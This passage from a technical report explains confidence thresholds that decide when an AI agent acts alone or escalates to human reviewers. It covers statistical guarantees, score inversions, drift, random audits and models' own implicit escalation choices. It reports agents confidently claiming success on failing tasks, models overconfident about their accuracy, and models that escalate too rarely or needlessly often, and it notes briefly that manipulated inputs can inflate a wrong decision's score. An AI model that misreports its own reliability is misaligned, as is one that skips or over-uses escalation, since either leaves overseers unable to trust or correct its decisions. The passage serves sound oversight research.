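| Settled automatically | 574 | 38.0% |

The answers on whether to commit were wrong in 10.6% of the automatically settled decisions. That is slightly above Liu and Du's 10% target, but well within chance variation for a sample of 574, so the threshold worked roughly as intended.

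The gate's benefit is less clear. A simple program that followed the pricing rules, with no model or confidence score, was just as accurate on the same 574 decisions. LoMASA did make fewer commitments whose margin fell below the floor the next day, 15 against the program's 26. It achieved this by calling in the manager on 53 of the 574 decisions, and only 11 of those calls were justified. That leaves 521 decisions, or 34% of the total, in which no person took part. No hard rule covered another 49 risky quotes, of which the models sent 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15.

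The second model settled only 1.5% of the commitment decisions itself, and Liu and Du suggest skipping that stage. They didn't measure how long people spent on the escalated quotes or how much of a burden the unnecessary escalations were for the manager, so we can't tell from their results whether 10% was a sensible target.

### What a statistical guarantee needs

Choosing the smallest threshold that meets a target error rate on one sample favours thresholds that happened to do well on that sample, so the true error rate can easily be higher than the measured one. To guarantee an error rate on future decisions, the operator needs a margin for sampling error, which requires a lot of data.

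In the simplest case, the retailer tests a single threshold and finds no errors among the accepted decisions. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing n correct decisions in a row would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The retailer therefore needs 299 accepted decisions without an error before it can say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%. With one error in the sample, it needs 473. Only accepted decisions count, so if half the claims pass the gate, the retailer has to check about 600 claims to get 299.

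In the refund example, method A's threshold of 0.90 lets through 750 claims with 35 errors. That measured error rate of 4.7% is too close to the retailer's 5% limit for a sample of this size to show that the true rate is below it. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 750 would contain 35 errors or fewer more than a third of the time. The retailer would need over two weeks of checked claims at the same error rate to rule out a true rate of 5% with 95% confidence. The threshold of 0.98 lets through 500 claims with 10 errors, which is much stronger evidence, because a true rate of 5% would produce 10 or fewer errors with a probability of only about 0.0005.

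Most operators will want to try several thresholds, and each extra try is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for correcting for this. The method computes a p-value for each candidate threshold, which is the greatest chance of getting a result at least this good if the threshold misses the target. It keeps the thresholds whose p-values are small enough. With the simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, someone who tries 20 thresholds and wants 95% confidence overall can keep only those with p-values of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. For a 1% error limit, an error-free sample would then need 597 accepted decisions instead of 299.

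The operator can use a less strict test by fixing the order of testing before looking at the data. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. This needs no further correction, because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With a 5% limit, the retailer would test 0.98, which passes, then 0.90, which fails. It would have to use 0.98 and send 500 claims a day to reviewers, twice as many as the raw error rates suggested.

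A related method gives a weaker promise for less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss on the next case. For a gate, the loss can be 1 if the agent acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method then picks the lowest threshold for which

(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of test cases, E is the number that passed the gate and were wrong, and α is the limit. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as if it were certain to be an error. In an example from *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), with 300 test cases and a limit of 6.5%, up to 18 wrong answers may pass, because 19/301 is 6.3% and 20/301 would be too much.

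Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky operator can end up with a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. It also differs in counting errors as a share of all cases, including the escalated ones. The retailer's threshold of 0.90 would meet a 4% limit of this kind, since 36/1,001 is 3.6%, even though 4.7% of the agent's own decisions are wrong.

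The basic method can't limit the error rate among accepted decisions, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold goes up. Raising the threshold can remove correct decisions and leave wrong ones, which raises the error rate among the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the method can fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) sets out one remedy, which is to replace each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but may make the threshold needlessly cautious.

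More data can't make up for an error limit that is too strict for the agent. According to Kotte, any method must escalate at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases, where μ is the agent's overall error rate and α is the limit on the error rate among accepted decisions. The refund agent is wrong on 13% of claims, so a 5% limit means escalating at least 8.4% of them, or 85 claims a day. A confidence score that ranked claims perfectly would reach that minimum by escalating only wrong decisions. Method A ranks them imperfectly, so it has to escalate 250 to get below 5%.

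Kotte also tried to certify thresholds for 716 combinations of model, task, score and target. At strict error limits, Kotte could certify only 80, even with the most successful of three statistical tests, largely because the models' average error rates were 33% or more on seven of the eight collections. Thresholds set without a guarantee missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. When Kotte moved thresholds from one collection to another where the model's error rate was above the limit, 14 of 16 failed to keep errors within it. The guarantees also require correct answers for the decisions that passed the gate. Reviewers see only the claims that failed, so the retailer must have someone check a random sample of the claims the agent settled alone.

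### Certifying a threshold for a whole task

An agent's steps depend on one another, so 299 right steps from 30 tasks are much weaker evidence than 299 right decisions on separate claims. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, avoid this problem by treating a whole task as one case. Their system, TSDS, follows ReDAct in passing an action to a larger model, rather than a person, when the action's perplexity exceeds a threshold. TSDS uses a second threshold to end the small model's reasoning once a probe on its activations indicates that the model has settled on an action.

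Farzaneh and Simeone used Learn then Test to find pairs of thresholds that meet a minimum success rate while sending at most 70% of steps to the larger model. Each requirement gets its own p-value, and a pair passes only if the larger of the two is low enough. If a pair passes, both requirements hold with 90% confidence.

They work through the calculation for a sample of 154 short programming problems, with a required success rate of 69%. They tried 45 pairs of thresholds, so the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.10/45, or 0.00222. The chosen pair solved 123 problems, with a p-value of 0.0018, and passed. The small model alone solved 119, with a p-value of 0.013, and failed. The system therefore had to solve about 80% of the sample to certify a success rate of 69%.

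That sample seems to have been lucky. Over 50 random splits, the settings TSDS selected solved an average of 71.4% of the test problems. A system with that true success rate would solve 123 out of 154 only about once in a hundred samples. The average is still above the required 69%, but an operator with 154 cases and a system only slightly better than its target should usually expect the test to certify nothing.

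The gate didn't raise the success rate on these problems either. The small model alone solved 71.9%, while TSDS passed 35% of the problems to the larger model and solved 71.4%. TSDS did use fewer reasoning tokens, 422 per problem against 1,183. On school arithmetic it improved both accuracy and token use, solving 89.0% with 18 tokens per problem, compared with 85.2% and 173 tokens for the small model alone.

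An operator who replaced the larger model with human reviewers would have to change two parts of this design. The first is the fallback. When no pair passes the test, TSDS uses the small model with no deferral, which respects the limit on calls to the larger model but abandons the target success rate. A retailer with no certified threshold would probably want every claim to go to a reviewer instead. The second is the testing. An answer at step three changes what the agent sees at step four, so each candidate pair needs its own runs. The multi-step tests had 20 pairs, and few experts would agree to work through the same tasks 20 times.

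### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers

So far the retailer has had enough reviewers for its threshold. Suppose a smaller shop has the same mix of claims but receives only 400 a day. Its ideal threshold of 0.92 sends 200 of them to review: 40 disputed deliveries, 60 items "not as described" and 100 damaged items. The shop has two reviewers, who can each spend six hours a day on claims at six minutes per claim, so together they can handle 120 a day.

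If the shop keeps its threshold at 0.92, the backlog grows by 80 claims a day. If it lowers the threshold to 0.90, reviewers get the 100 claims that score below 0.90 and have room for 20 of the damaged-item claims, which score exactly 0.90. With reviewers who are right 97% of the time, a $5 review of a damaged-item claim prevents $7 of expected error, so skipping 80 of these reviews costs the shop $160 a day. Keeping the threshold at 0.92 and letting the agent's decision stand on whichever 80 claims the reviewers hadn't reached would cost about $1,280 a day, because some of those claims would be disputed deliveries.

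The cost rule can account for limited staff if the price of a review includes the other work it displaces. When the queue is full, each review takes the place of one that would have prevented $7 of expected error. Using $7 in the rule instead of $5 gives the same threshold of 0.90 (0.97 − 0.07). *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a similar effect in a model of people checking AI drafts, where reviewers' time becomes more expensive as they approach capacity, so a draft has to be riskier to justify a review. For the same reason, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of asking an expert as changing with the queue. A shop could lower its threshold on busy afternoons and raise it again when the reviewers catch up.

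The threshold should leave some of the 120 places unfilled. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models review as a standard queue, in which waiting times stay finite only if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers can handle them. If claims arrive at random during the six hours, the average wait in that model before a review begins is about 14 minutes at 100 escalations a day and more than an hour at 115. Claims still waiting at closing time require a separate decision.

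Research on deferral has only recently considered limits on reviewers' capacity. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most work in the field learns a rule from past data for one model and one human, and papers that include workload have mostly kept to this offline approach. *Abstain or Escalate*, a tianpan.co blog post on product design, gives the example of a service that handles 100,000 cases a day. Escalating 15% of them at three minutes each takes 750 hours of reviewing a day, or about 95 full-time staff. The post recommends setting the threshold based on the reviewer hours available.

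The same post states that most consumer services can sustain an escalation rate of 8% to 15%, but gives no data or calculation for the range. Vendor guides usually don't show how they derived their round figures either, and an operator has little reason to copy them. The right rate depends on costs, the mix of cases and how well the score ranks them. For the refund retailer, escalating half of all claims is cheaper than any lower rate in the cost table. LoMASA involved a person in about 66% of its decisions, including those that its hard rules sent to the manager.

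### Separate thresholds for separate actions

A single threshold treats all errors as equally expensive. With a $5 review and 97% accurate reviewers, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.72 for an action whose errors cost $20, such as issuing a small store credit, and 0.96 for one whose errors cost $500. Thresholds can also vary with reviewer accuracy. If reviewers get only 60% of the "not as described" claims right, the threshold for those claims falls to 0.55 and the agent decides them all itself.

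An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of case. At a threshold of 0.90, the refund agent's 4.7% error rate combines 2% on lost parcels with 10% on damaged items. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how high the hidden rate can be for the fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and text of an email. Its system estimates how strongly untrusted text has influenced each field, and blocks or escalates the field if the influence is too strong. If a type of field makes up a share q of all fields, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/q within that type. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% would allow an error rate of up to about 8% among them.

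In one collection of simulated attacks, a single threshold with an overall limit of 10% produced violations in only 2.9% of fields, yet let through every attacked recipient or account. When recipient and account fields had a separate threshold and a 1% limit, violations averaged 0.3% or less for each of six models. But this made the system much less useful. Rahman and colleagues' measure of utility was between 9% and 15%, compared with up to 43% for single thresholds that exceeded the limit. The score in this comparison also used the attacker's text, which a real system wouldn't have, so results would probably be worse in practice.

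Each type of decision that has its own threshold needs its own data. With conformal risk control, the lowest risk limit that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples of that type. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in the test samples, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with other high-risk fields. For an action that is both rare and dangerous, a hard rule will often work better than a threshold the operator can't test.

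### Declining instead of escalating

Some designs use two cutoffs. In tianpan.co's version, the system answers when confidence is high, asks a reviewer when it falls between the cutoffs, and declines the request when it is low, preferably directing the user somewhere more useful. The argument is that a reviewer needs only a few minutes for a case in the middle range but would waste time on a very uncertain one, which lies outside the system's competence.

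The cost rule alone doesn't justify a lower cutoff, below which the agent declines a case instead of escalating it. If reviewers are equally accurate on every case, escalating costs the same at a score of 0.40 as at 0.65. Declining also has a fixed cost, so whichever option is cheaper for one uncertain case is cheaper for all of them. A lower cutoff makes sense only if reviewers, like the agent, are less likely to be right on lower-scoring cases, or if the most uncertain cases take much longer to review.

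The refund agent's lowest scores, at 0.50, belong to disputed deliveries, which a reviewer can resolve by calling the depot. With reviewers who are right 97% of the time, each of these reviews saves $42 on average, more than for any other kind of claim. A lower cutoff of 0.60 would turn away customers with these claims. Such a cutoff may make sense for an assistant that answers questions from the public, where a very low score can mean that nobody in the company knows the answer.

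A better basis for declining is an estimate of whether a reviewer could help. If turning a customer away costs $30, the retailer should decline rather than escalate only when $5 + (1 − h) × $100 is more than $30, or when h is below 0.75. The agent's confidence score doesn't measure h, but the retailer could estimate h from what tianpan.co calls escalation yield, the share of escalated cases in which the reviewer's answer was meaningfully better than the agent's draft. If the yield for some kind of claim stays near zero, reviewing those claims achieves little, whatever their confidence scores.

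## When a higher score does not mean a better decision

Raising a threshold makes the decisions an agent takes on its own more accurate only if higher-scoring decisions are more often correct. A gate that has worked for months can also stop working even if nobody changes its settings.

### The condition for a stricter threshold to help

Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem, from March 2026, shows that raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than everything above it. A band that breaks this condition is called an inversion.

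To prove it, compare a lower threshold s with a higher threshold t. Of the decisions that pass at s, let w be the share that also pass at t, and let B be the accuracy of the rest, which score between s and t. Then

SA(s) = w × SA(t) + (1 − w) × B

so SA(s) is a weighted average of SA(t) and B. If B is no higher than SA(t), then SA(s) can't be higher either, and raising the threshold from s to t does no harm. If B is higher than SA(t), so is SA(s), and raising the threshold lowers accuracy. The argument works for any pair of thresholds, which proves both directions.

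Suppose 100 refund decisions score between 0.90 and 0.95, of which 90 are right, and another 100 score above 0.95, of which 85 are right. With a threshold of 0.90, the decisions left to the agent are 87.5% accurate. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowers that to 85%, and the retailer pays for 100 more reviews. If the reviewers make no mistakes, total errors still fall from 25 to 15. But reviewing the 100 higher-scoring decisions instead would have left only 10 errors.

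The condition compares a band with all the bands above it combined, so two neighbouring bands can be in the wrong order without selective accuracy falling as the threshold rises. If three equal-sized bands, from lowest to highest confidence, are 80%, 75% and 95% accurate, selective accuracy still rises from 83% to 85% to 95% as the threshold moves up.

Doku calls the conditions straightforward and says that they "essentially require that confidence means what it should". An operator can use the theorem to check a gate before switching it on, by taking past decisions that played no part in building the score, sorting them into bands by score and looking for inversions. Doku also suggests a quicker check, the rank correlation between score and accuracy.

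Checking accuracy by band takes roughly 700 decisions per band to reliably detect an inversion like the earlier example, where the lower band is 90% accurate and the higher band 85%. With only 100 decisions per band, the inversion would fail to show up about one time in six.

### Inversions in language models' scores

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) proves the same result for a system that uses a language model to answer scientific questions. The language model splits each question into conditions, and a second model compares each condition with the source text. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition.

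Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the system with six language models. On scientific claims, errors became less frequent as the system answered fewer cases. They describe the same pattern for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but their figures imply that the lowest-scoring answers were right more often than the rest. With GPT-4o mini, the system was wrong on 51.5% of the questions when it answered all of them and on 56.0% when it answered only the most confident 80%, so the fifth it held back had an error rate of only about a third. The other five models also had higher error rates at 80% coverage than at full coverage. Much stricter thresholds did help, since the error rate averaged over all coverage levels was below the rate at full coverage. One plausible cause of the higher error at 80% coverage is that a single well-supported condition is enough for a high score, even when the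 evidence on the others is weak.

Long lists of options can also cause inversions, which matters for an agent that chooses among many tools or actions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had language models pick the response that people preferred from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. They measured agreement with people at 20 thresholds and counted the pairs of thresholds in which the stricter one gave lower agreement. With an uninformative score, about half of the pairs would be inverted this way. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, the share of inverted pairs rose from 14% with 5 candidates to 34% with 20. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers, it rose from 24% to 46%, which is close to random.

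Li and colleagues attribute this to probability spreading over more candidates. Spreading probably lowers some scores by a much larger factor than others, which could change the order of cases. If the refund agent chooses among twenty reply templates and three of them suit a customer equally well, each may get a probability of about 0.3. A case with one plausible but wrong template may get 0.6.

Li and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The system first draws up a shortlist, using labelled cases to make it long enough to contain people's choice with a set probability, such as 90%. It then picks a response only if that response leads the rest of the shortlist by a large enough margin. In each stage, no more than 8% of the pairs were in the wrong order. With a 90% target at both stages, the guaranteed agreement is 81% (0.9 × 0.9). This guarantee assumes that the shortlist is no more likely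 to miss people's choice when the margin is large, which they checked but could not prove.

Sometimes the score ranks people in the wrong order. One of Doku's tests used a score with hand-set weights to sort people who had clicked an online advertisement into low, medium and high tiers by how likely they were to buy. A larger share of the low tier bought than of the medium tier (9.3% against 6.9%). A standard statistical model given the same information put the tiers in the right order, with purchase rates of 4.8%, 7.6% and 14.5%.

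### Missing data and missing context

Doku explains inversions mainly by distinguishing structural from contextual uncertainty. Structural uncertainty arises when a system has too little data about a case, such as a new customer or a rare product. Contextual uncertainty arises when the system lacks information about present conditions, so its data, however plentiful, describes a situation that no longer exists. A score that measures how much data the system has can detect only structural uncertainty.

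The refund agent could face both. If the retailer hires a new carrier, the agent has few past claims to go on, and a score that reflects this will send more of the new carrier's claims to reviewers. Suppose instead that the main carrier starts to report parcels lost after two days without a scan instead of ten, and many of these parcels turn up later. The carrier's reports look the same as before, so the agent still approves the claims with a score of 0.98, but only 85% of these approvals are now right. With method A, the agent's own decisions are 86.7% accurate at a threshold of 0.90 and 85% at 0.98. The change has created an inversion, which is harder to suspect because the score is based on thousands of older claims.

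Doku tested the distinction on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. A model learned from some of the ratings and predicted others. One test held out whole users, so the model knew nothing about them. Another trained the model on early ratings and tested it on later ones. The main confidence score was a count of past ratings: the film's count for new users, and the smaller of the user's and the film's counts for the later period. Doku then withheld the least confident predictions in steps of 5% and measured the error of the rest (the root-mean-square error, where lower is better):

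| Share withheld | New users, by rating counts | Later period, by rating counts | Later period, at random | Later period, by recency | Later period, by disagreement of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.028 | 1.021 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.025 | 1.017 | 1.004 |
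| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.018 | 1.001 |

For new users, each increase in the share of predictions withheld reduced the error. But a long rating history doesn't show that a person's taste has stayed the same. For the later period, withholding predictions by rating count reduced the error up to 10% and then increased it. Withholding a quarter of them this way left a larger error than withholding none or withholding a quarter at random.

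Scores more closely related to the problem did better. One used recency, meaning how long ago the user and the film last had ratings and how quickly ratings were arriving. Another, which gave the best results, was based on five models trained from different random starting points, with disagreement among them treated as low confidence. Combining counts with recency was worse than using recency alone. In one version, withholding a quarter of the predictions raised the error to 1.043 because the counts had too much weight in the combined score.

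These effects are small, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence that counts fail under drift comes from one split of one dataset. The results also cast doubt on the quicker of Doku's two checks, the rank correlation between counts and accuracy. This correlation was 0.061 for new users, 0.043 for the later period and 0.015 in a third test on new films, where withholding predictions helped slightly. Counts failed in the later period, which had the middle value, so the correlation alone would not have revealed the failure.

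### How much can pass at high accuracy

A score can satisfy the theorem at every threshold and still be of little use. Doku also tested a gate on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of patient records. The system had to assign each stay to one of 12 care pathways, and did so correctly 34.8% of the time. Accuracy rose in each of five score bands, from 23% to 94%, and calibration was good (an ECE of 0.032). But few cases passed at a useful level of accuracy:

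| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

At 93% accuracy, people would still handle 97% of the cases. The figure for the strictest threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from about 90 stays with roughly one error. Doku argues that even 3% is worth having at scale, since a system with 100,000 cases a month would settle 3,000 without human review. At 93% accuracy, about 210 of those decisions would be wrong.

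How much work a gate can take over depends mainly on how many errors remain among its highest scores, and average measures such as AUROC can hide this. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores for the answers of a small language model with 2 billion parameters. Nearly all the questions asked for a fact in a given passage, and the model got 81% of them right. For each score, they found the share of answers that could pass at 95% accuracy. They then repeated this on six collections of questions from other sources, where the model was right 65% of the time:

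| Score | AUROC, original sources | Coverage at 95% accuracy, original sources | Coverage at 95% accuracy, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Classifier on the text (random forest) | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Same model as judge, in a separate call | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

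Coverage at an AUROC of 0.80 was at most about a third of coverage at 0.88, even though the two scores look fairly close. The model's stated confidence took only 8 different values over 10,705 answers, so there were hardly any places to put a threshold.

On the new sources, even the best score let through only a third as many answers as before. Those figures are optimistic because Alves and Vermeersch chose and tested each threshold on the same answers. When they left the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. The new questions were harder and the classifier ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. It covers one small model and no agent tasks, so the drop may be a different size in other systems, but an operator should expect some loss when an agent starts to handle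 a new kind of request.

### Confident errors and shared errors

In the original refund example, 500 lost-parcel claims score 0.98, and the agent gets 10 of them wrong. No threshold can separate these 10 from the other 490, because all 500 have the same score. The retailer must either review all 500 or accept the errors.

Agents appear to make confident errors often on longer tasks. In the software repairs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, agents gave similarly high estimates of their chance of success for repairs that succeeded and repairs that failed. They were 5.5 times as likely to predict success confidently on a failing task as to doubt a successful one. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ from task to task.

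A failed task can look just like a successful one to the agent. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders groceries and adds the delivery slot to a calendar. Each program it calls reports success, and the agent states a confidence of 0.90. But it never specified the slot, so the delivery date defaulted to the current day.

Their remedy is to give the model a record of its past results. For each new task, the system finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often the model succeeded. It also shows the model those cases, with a short lesson from each, and prompts it for a new estimate. The final score is the average of the past success rate and the new estimate. If a model states 0.9 on a kind of task where it usually succeeds six times in ten, the record lowers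 its score.

On agent tasks, withholding the 10% of attempts with the lowest scores raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. A gate that withholds so few attempts can't make a weak agent reliable, however good the confidence score is. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks, withholding a tenth of them can raise the success rate to 55.6% at most. A record of past results may also be misleading after conditions change, much as the rating counts were.

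Adding a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. If a checking model's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's and it misses 20% of errors, it would leave about 2 of the 10 wrong lost-parcel decisions undetected. But if 8 of the 10 occurred because the carrier attached its report to the wrong order, and both models read that report, about 8 would remain. In the system of Abdaljalil and colleagues, the model that compares conditions with the source text affects both the answer and the confidence score, so if it misreads a sentence, the system can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

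Checking with a different company's model doesn't remove the problem, since the models from three companies in Kaddour and colleagues' study made mostly the same wrong predictions. A check that uses other evidence, such as a call to the depot, is more likely to catch an error that both models make. People who want a particular outcome can also manipulate what an agent reads so that a wrong decision gets a high score.

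### Testing whether the gate changes anything

A score that ranks decisions well may still not improve them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested gates that reworded the prompt several times and replaced the model's answer if too few of the new answers matched it. In one set of tests with a small model, the score had an AUROC of 0.990, but every task had the same outcome as it would have without the gate, even though the gate made 4.32 times as many calls to the model.

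Sethi breaks the effect of a gate into corrections and harms. Let e be the share of escalated decisions that were wrong, r the share of those that the fallback corrects, and h the share of right decisions that the fallback spoils. The net gain per escalated decision is

e × r − (1 − e) × h

Sethi's fallback was another sample from the same model, but the formula also works for a human reviewer. At a threshold of 0.90, method A escalates 250 refund claims, and the model's decision is wrong on 95 of them, so e is 0.38. If reviewers are right 97% of the time, escalation gains 0.35 correct decisions per escalated claim, or about 87 a day. Neither r nor h can be calculated from an AUROC alone.

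The formula also shows when a trial is too small to be worth running. A gate can improve only decisions that the agent would have got wrong, so the number of errors limits how many outcomes can improve. A standard paired test needs at least six changed outcomes, all in the gate's favour, to reach significance at the 5% level, because six in the same direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time. In one of Sethi's comparisons, the gate could reach only four errors, so even a perfect gate could not have produced a significant result. A retailer that tried its gate on 30 claims would have the same problem, since an agent that is wrong 13% of the time would make about four errors.

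Sethi also recommends recording how often the gate acts. In a larger experiment, none of the gates that used a check replaced any answers on 60 arithmetic problems, so the comparison could not show whether the checks worked.

### Errors that the gate never shows to anyone

The change in the carrier's reports would be hard to notice from the retailer's daily records. With the threshold at 0.90, reviewers see only the 250 claims that score lower, and the agent is as accurate on those as it was before. The escalation rate stays at 25%, but the agent makes 75 errors a day on lost parcels instead of 10. Customers who are wrongly refused a refund may complain, but those who receive both the refund and the parcel probably won't.

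Retraining the score on reviewers' answers doesn't solve this. Reviewers judge only claims below the threshold, so their answers would be the same whether the agent made 10 errors on lost parcels or 75. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because a record of only escalated tasks has no results for tasks the agent was confident about.

The retailer can find the missing errors by having reviewers decide a random sample of the claims that passed. Alves and Vermeersch recommend this both to notice drift and to collect new training data. Suppose reviewers check 20 of the 500 lost-parcel claims each day. Over five days, they would find about 2 errors at the old error rate and 15 at the new one. If the retailer investigates whenever reviewers find six or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1.5% of five-day periods and will miss a change of this size less than once in 500.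 The audit costs $100 a day at $5 a review, while the extra errors cost $6,500 a day at $100 each.

The sample has to be random, because reviewers who choose claims that look odd will tend to miss the errors that look normal. When the retailer adds the audited claims to its training data, it should count each one as 25 claims, because reviewers checked only one in 25. Even a well-run audit is a slow way to find rare mistakes. If the agent makes one disastrous error in every thousand lost-parcel claims, reviewers would find one about every 50 days.

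Recalibrating after an audit reveals a problem usually leaves a poor ranking unchanged. Doku tested regular recalibration on the later film ratings, in four successive blocks of 5,000. At each block, the system re-estimated the accuracy of each score band from the previous block and reset the threshold. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without it. The difference came from the first block, which had no earlier data, and the two methods were nearly identical after that. New thresholds couldn't help because the counts contained no information about whose tastes had changed.

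The refund retailer is in a better position because the change affects one recognizable kind of claim. It can recalibrate the score for lost parcels separately, which lowers it from 0.98 to 0.85 and sends all 500 claims to reviewers. That stops the errors but triples reviews to 750 a day. To let the sound claims skip review again, the score would have to include the number of days since the last scan, which separates the carrier's early reports from the reliable ones.

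## When the model itself decides whether to ask

In the gates described so far, a program outside the model compares a confidence score with a threshold to determine whether the agent may act. Many agents have no such program. Instead, the designer gives the model a way to contact a person, and the model chooses when to use it. For example, the coding agent Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions. The refund retailer could give its agent an "ask a reviewer" command and add "Ask if you aren't sure" to the prompt.

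This is easy to build because it needs no score. But the model still acts on some claims and escalates others, so it has an implicit threshold, which the retailer didn't choose and can discover only by observing what the model does.

### Inferring a hidden threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models from four families. They used records of real human decisions: whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. They used a fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, as a check.

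In each case, the model first predicted the person's decision and gave one sentence of reasoning. In a second turn, it saw its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate. Most cases included a hint about how predictable the decision was, such as the fact that a lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. Because every model got the same hints, the remaining differences in escalation should mostly reflect how cautious each model is.

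For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. Suppose a model escalates 70% of cases when accuracy is 60%, and 40% when accuracy is 90%. The line between those points crosses 50% at an accuracy of 80%.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
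| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even for predictions that are certain to be right. Neither model size nor model family explains the differences. The larger Qwen model was 25 percentage points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A retailer that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without changing its prompt could lose many of its escalations.

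An implicit threshold is also much less exact than an explicit one. The model in the invented example has an implicit threshold of 80%, but it still acts on 30% of the cases where it is only 60% accurate. A program with a threshold of 0.80 and calibrated scores would escalate all of them. All eight models escalated less overall as accuracy rose, but several escalated more again in places.

### Confidence and caution

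The researchers then removed the hints, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate from its escalation rate. If the model in the example escalates 45% of cases without hints, its line gives a self-estimated accuracy of 85%. If it is actually right 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 10 points.

Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. In individual conditions, GPT-5-mini's self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on Wikipedia comments. An operator who checked only the average would miss both errors, because the model's average self-estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%.

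A model can be highly confident and still have a high threshold for acting without asking. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and one of the two highest thresholds. The operator therefore has to measure both self-estimate and threshold, and changing the model can alter either.

The self-estimates depend on a model escalating for the same reasons with and without a hint, which seems doubtful for some subjects. The six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of the self-driving dilemmas, and the hints made little difference for most models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this appropriate for ethical dilemmas. It also suggests that the subject of a case can affect escalation more than the model's chance of being right.

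### Telling the model what errors cost

If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the cost rule gives a threshold of 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models about this cost ratio, let them reason at greater length, or did both. They then counted how often each model's choice to act or escalate matched the rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint about accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
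| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are a little unfair to the models, which had no way of knowing that the threshold should be 75%. When the prompt gave the cost ratio, more reasoning added 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Qwen still made the wrong choice about one time in five, even though the prompt included both the accuracy and the costs. Its gain is also less certain, because its reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

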